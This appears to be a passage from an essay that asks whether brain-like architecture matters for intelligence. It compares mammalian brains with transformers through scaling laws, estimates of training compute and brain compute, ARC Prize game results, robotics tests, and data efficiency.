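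*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Some of the ideas needed for a solution may therefore already have been in the human literature, although this doesn't show that OpenAI's system used them.

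But copying can't explain the results, because nobody had written down the proofs and, to the best of the physicists' knowledge, the answers to their problems were not publicly available. The models must have learned general methods from the text and applied them to new cases. An earlier network, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned with no human examples at all. In 2017 it started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. However, AlphaZero was narrow, and people supplied the rules and the definition of winning.

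Individual people also depend on inherited culture. Cannell remarked that a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal, and no such person would prove theorems. But the human species built up its culture without any earlier text to learn from. No AI system has done anything comparable, and nobody has run a serious test at the scale of today's models. Language models therefore show what a non-mammalian design can do with an existing culture, but not whether such a design could have started one.

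Artificial neural networks also provide little evidence about how hard it was for evolution to find a good design. People designed transformers on purpose, after decades of research on networks that had begun as simplified models of neurons.

In *The space of minds*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy treats animal intelligence as a small region in a large space of possible intelligences. Natural selection shaped animals to survive in a dangerous and social world, where failing at any one of many tasks could mean death. Language models developed under different pressures, chiefly to imitate text, earn rewards on set tasks and please users. Karpathy considers this difference in selection pressures more important than the difference between brain tissue and transformers. If he is right, the mammalian brain architecture solves an animal's problems, and there is little reason to expect it in other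 kinds of intelligence. But he adds that training on human text makes language models partly like animal minds, so they are a poor sample of the other intelligences that may be possible.

### Better constants and better exponents

Even if many designs can work, some may improve much more than others as they grow. Patel's character compared the primate brain to the transformer for this reason. His comparison also included an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. *Will scaling work?* does not measure the difference between the two networks, but several teams have.

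In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers, but they stopped improving after roughly 100 tokens, while transformers kept benefiting from the earlier text. Changing the transformer's shape mattered much less. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a small effect on performance. That fits Cannell's distinction between an architecture and its settings.

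In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten designs and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. The standard transformer scaled best overall, though other designs beat it at some sizes.

A design can improve on another in two ways. Suppose that a network's error falls with the computation used to train it:

error = *A* × *C*⁻ᵇ

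*C* is the number of operations, and the constant *A* and exponent *b* depend on the design. A lower *A* saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, while a higher *b* saves a proportion that grows with scale.

Suppose an old design has *b* = 0.05. One rival has the same exponent but needs a third of the computation. A second rival has *b* = 0.06 but doesn't match the old design until 10¹⁸ operations.

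| Operations used by the old design | Saving from the better constant | Saving from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3 times | none |
| 10²⁴ | 3 times | 10 times |
| 10³⁰ | 3 times | 100 times |

An engineer who tested only small networks would choose the wrong rival.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the gain in AI training efficiency to a change of architecture whose benefit grows with scale. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that transformers improved faster with added computation, whereas many other innovations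 gave about the same saving at every size. Including this difference raised the gain they could explain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. That figure is extrapolated from modest experiments, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as the largest transformers use.

This is good evidence that architecture can change how much a system gains from scale. It also shows how a scalable design can spread before anyone needs it to scale. Transformers process all the tokens of a training passage at once, so they trained faster than LSTMs on chips that do many calculations in parallel. Sutskever recalled in a 2025 interview with Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of that era's graphics processors. Barron and colleagues proposed a similar history for brain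 designs.

A difference in exponent that is decisive for AI could be fairly unimportant among animals, because brains cover a much smaller range of sizes. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If neurons behaved like computation in the example, and two designs were equal at the size of a mouse brain, the one with the better exponent would save a factor of only 3.3 at human size. Between a macaw's pallium and a human cortex, which has about eight times as many neurons, it would save a factor of 1.4. For design to explain most of the difference between a human and a macaw, the exponents of brains would have to differ much more than in the example.

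### A brain's lifetime and a training run

Cannell regarded AI as the best confirmation of his theory because AI systems began to match people once their training used about as much computation as a brain uses while it learns. He estimated that amount at around 10²⁵ operations.

A rough estimate for the brain multiplies four numbers:

operations = synapses × signals per second × operations per signal × seconds

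A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one signal per second and performing one operation per signal, would perform 10²³ operations in 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years). Cannell's figure is 100 times higher, which would take, for example, ten signals per second and ten operations per signal. Neither number is absurd, but ten signals per second is probably high as an average over the whole brain.

Joseph Carlsmith (2020) reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Many of his estimates fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, which over 32 years adds up to between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations.

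The usual estimate for training a transformer is six operations per parameter per training token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, the model Cannell had in mind, but outside estimates are near 2 × 10²⁵.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 both fall within the range for the brain, although GPT-3 was far less capable, so Cannell's comparison can't predict which model should have matched a person. It is evidence against the view that machines would need a million times the brain's computation. The comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth, and it counts all of the brain's activity, most of which has nothing to do with language.

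The AI researcher Beren Millidge compared the sizes of brains and language models, treating each synapse as one parameter. He put the whole brain at 10 to 30 trillion parameters and its two main language areas at 400 to 700 billion, close to the size of the largest language models of 2022. His own inputs for the language areas, 6 per cent of 16 billion cortical neurons with 1,000 synapses each, give nearly a trillion. He concluded that brains and transformers get about the same ability from each parameter. Hearing doesn't fit this conclusion well. By his figures, the auditory cortex has at least 700 billion parameters, but a speech-recognition model with just over one billion transcribes speech almost as well as people do. The auditory cortex does much more than transcribe speech, so this comparison may be unfair, and the same could be true of the one for language.

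### The claims of 2023

Cannell conceded in 2023 that GPT-4 was weak at planning, creativity and controlling a body. He thought it lacked a few main components that all intelligent brains have, and that engineers would probably add them soon. He was right about planning, as Astra's results on unfamiliar games show.

Those results are also partly due to design. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. With the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7 per cent at the highest effort setting. The second also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, and the score rose to 98.6 per cent. At the low effort setting, the score rose from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent. The trained network was the same each time, so the improvement came mostly from a better arrangement of memory.

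Cannell also said that robotics is harder than language, and the evidence so far supports this. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. This division of labour is a little like the one between the cortex and the older parts of the brain that control movement. Robotics may also lag because the internet contains far more text than recordings of robot movements.

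Ruthenis's suspicion that language models only filled in learned templates may have been right in 2023, but it is implausible for current models. Astra recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a compact notation it made up as it played. This is close to the modelling and planning he regarded as the mark of general intelligence. His claim that the models of 2023 revealed little about alignment is harder to check, because the greater ability of later models doesn't show whether the earlier ones were informative.

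Evidence on his all-or-nothing view is mixed. Once a model has worked out the mechanics of an ARC Prize game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, which looks a little like a threshold. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The physics results look gradual. The five agents solved 21, 27, 34, 46 and 49 of the 50 problems, with no gap separating agents that could do research calculations from agents that couldn't.

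Chandra and colleagues also report from experience that agents still choose research problems badly, concentrating on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, and rarely switch to a related but easier problem when they get stuck. They had no measurements of this and allowed that other researchers might have had different experiences.

### Learning from less data

The best remaining argument for a brain-like design is that people learn from far less data than language models do. Millidge calculated that someone who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion tokens. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,500 times as many.

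Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but is less promising than a student who does well after 100. He said evolution may have given people a lot of built-in help with vision, hearing and movement, but can hardly have done so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Because people also learn those subjects quickly and reliably, he suspects that the brain uses a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about the method but would not discuss them.

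Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks the brain's advantage may come from its reward functions, the signals that determine what it learns. In a December 2025 interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he suggested that AI researchers have neglected them. Language models mostly learn from one simple signal, such as whether they predicted the next token. Evolution may have built many signals that act on different brain regions at different ages.

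Marblestone drew on a theory by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. It holds that older parts of the brain contain inborn detectors, such as one that makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Other regions learn to predict the flinch from anything the cortex represents, so the word "spider" can trigger the same response, although no gene refers to words. A few inborn rules, taking up little of the genome, could therefore guide learning about things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone cited surveys of the mouse brain that found many more unusual cell types in these older regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if the older regions contain more inborn wiring. He acknowledged that the theory is speculative.

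If Marblestone is right, design matters, because a brain's learning rules are part of its architecture, but the neocortex would not be the important part. He thinks a mouse's cortex is much like a human's, and leans towards the view that the cortex's potential existed long before humans had a reason to expand it. When Patel asked whether Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts showed that primates had a more scalable cortex, Marblestone answered "Maybe" and said he didn't know the subject deeply.

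The strongest reply to Sutskever is that the comparison depends on when one starts counting experience. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours already has more than 15 years of experience and whatever evolution supplied. A trained model can also learn something new from very little experience. In games it had not seen before, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person. That result, which came after the interview, counts only the model's experience within each game, not its enormous training. On this view, training takes the place of both evolution and childhood. However, evolution could pass on only what fits in a 750-megabyte genome, which is much smaller than a model's training data.

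Scale might also explain part of why people need less data than language models. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same performance with fewer examples, and a human brain has more synapses than most language models have parameters. Millidge adds that people choose what to look at and try out, so their data may be more useful than random text. He also notes that AI developers had long been short of computation rather than data, so they had little reason to make their systems learn from less of it.

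A machine can be generally intelligent even if it learns less efficiently than a person, but an animal has to learn within one lifetime and on a limited supply of food. Reading 15 trillion tokens would take a person about 120,000 years. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy, at electricity prices, to play one of the games in its test, while Astra's best run on the test cost about $19,000. Animals therefore probably needed a design that learns from little data and uses little energy. But bees and crows also learn from little data, so that design doesn't have to be mammalian.
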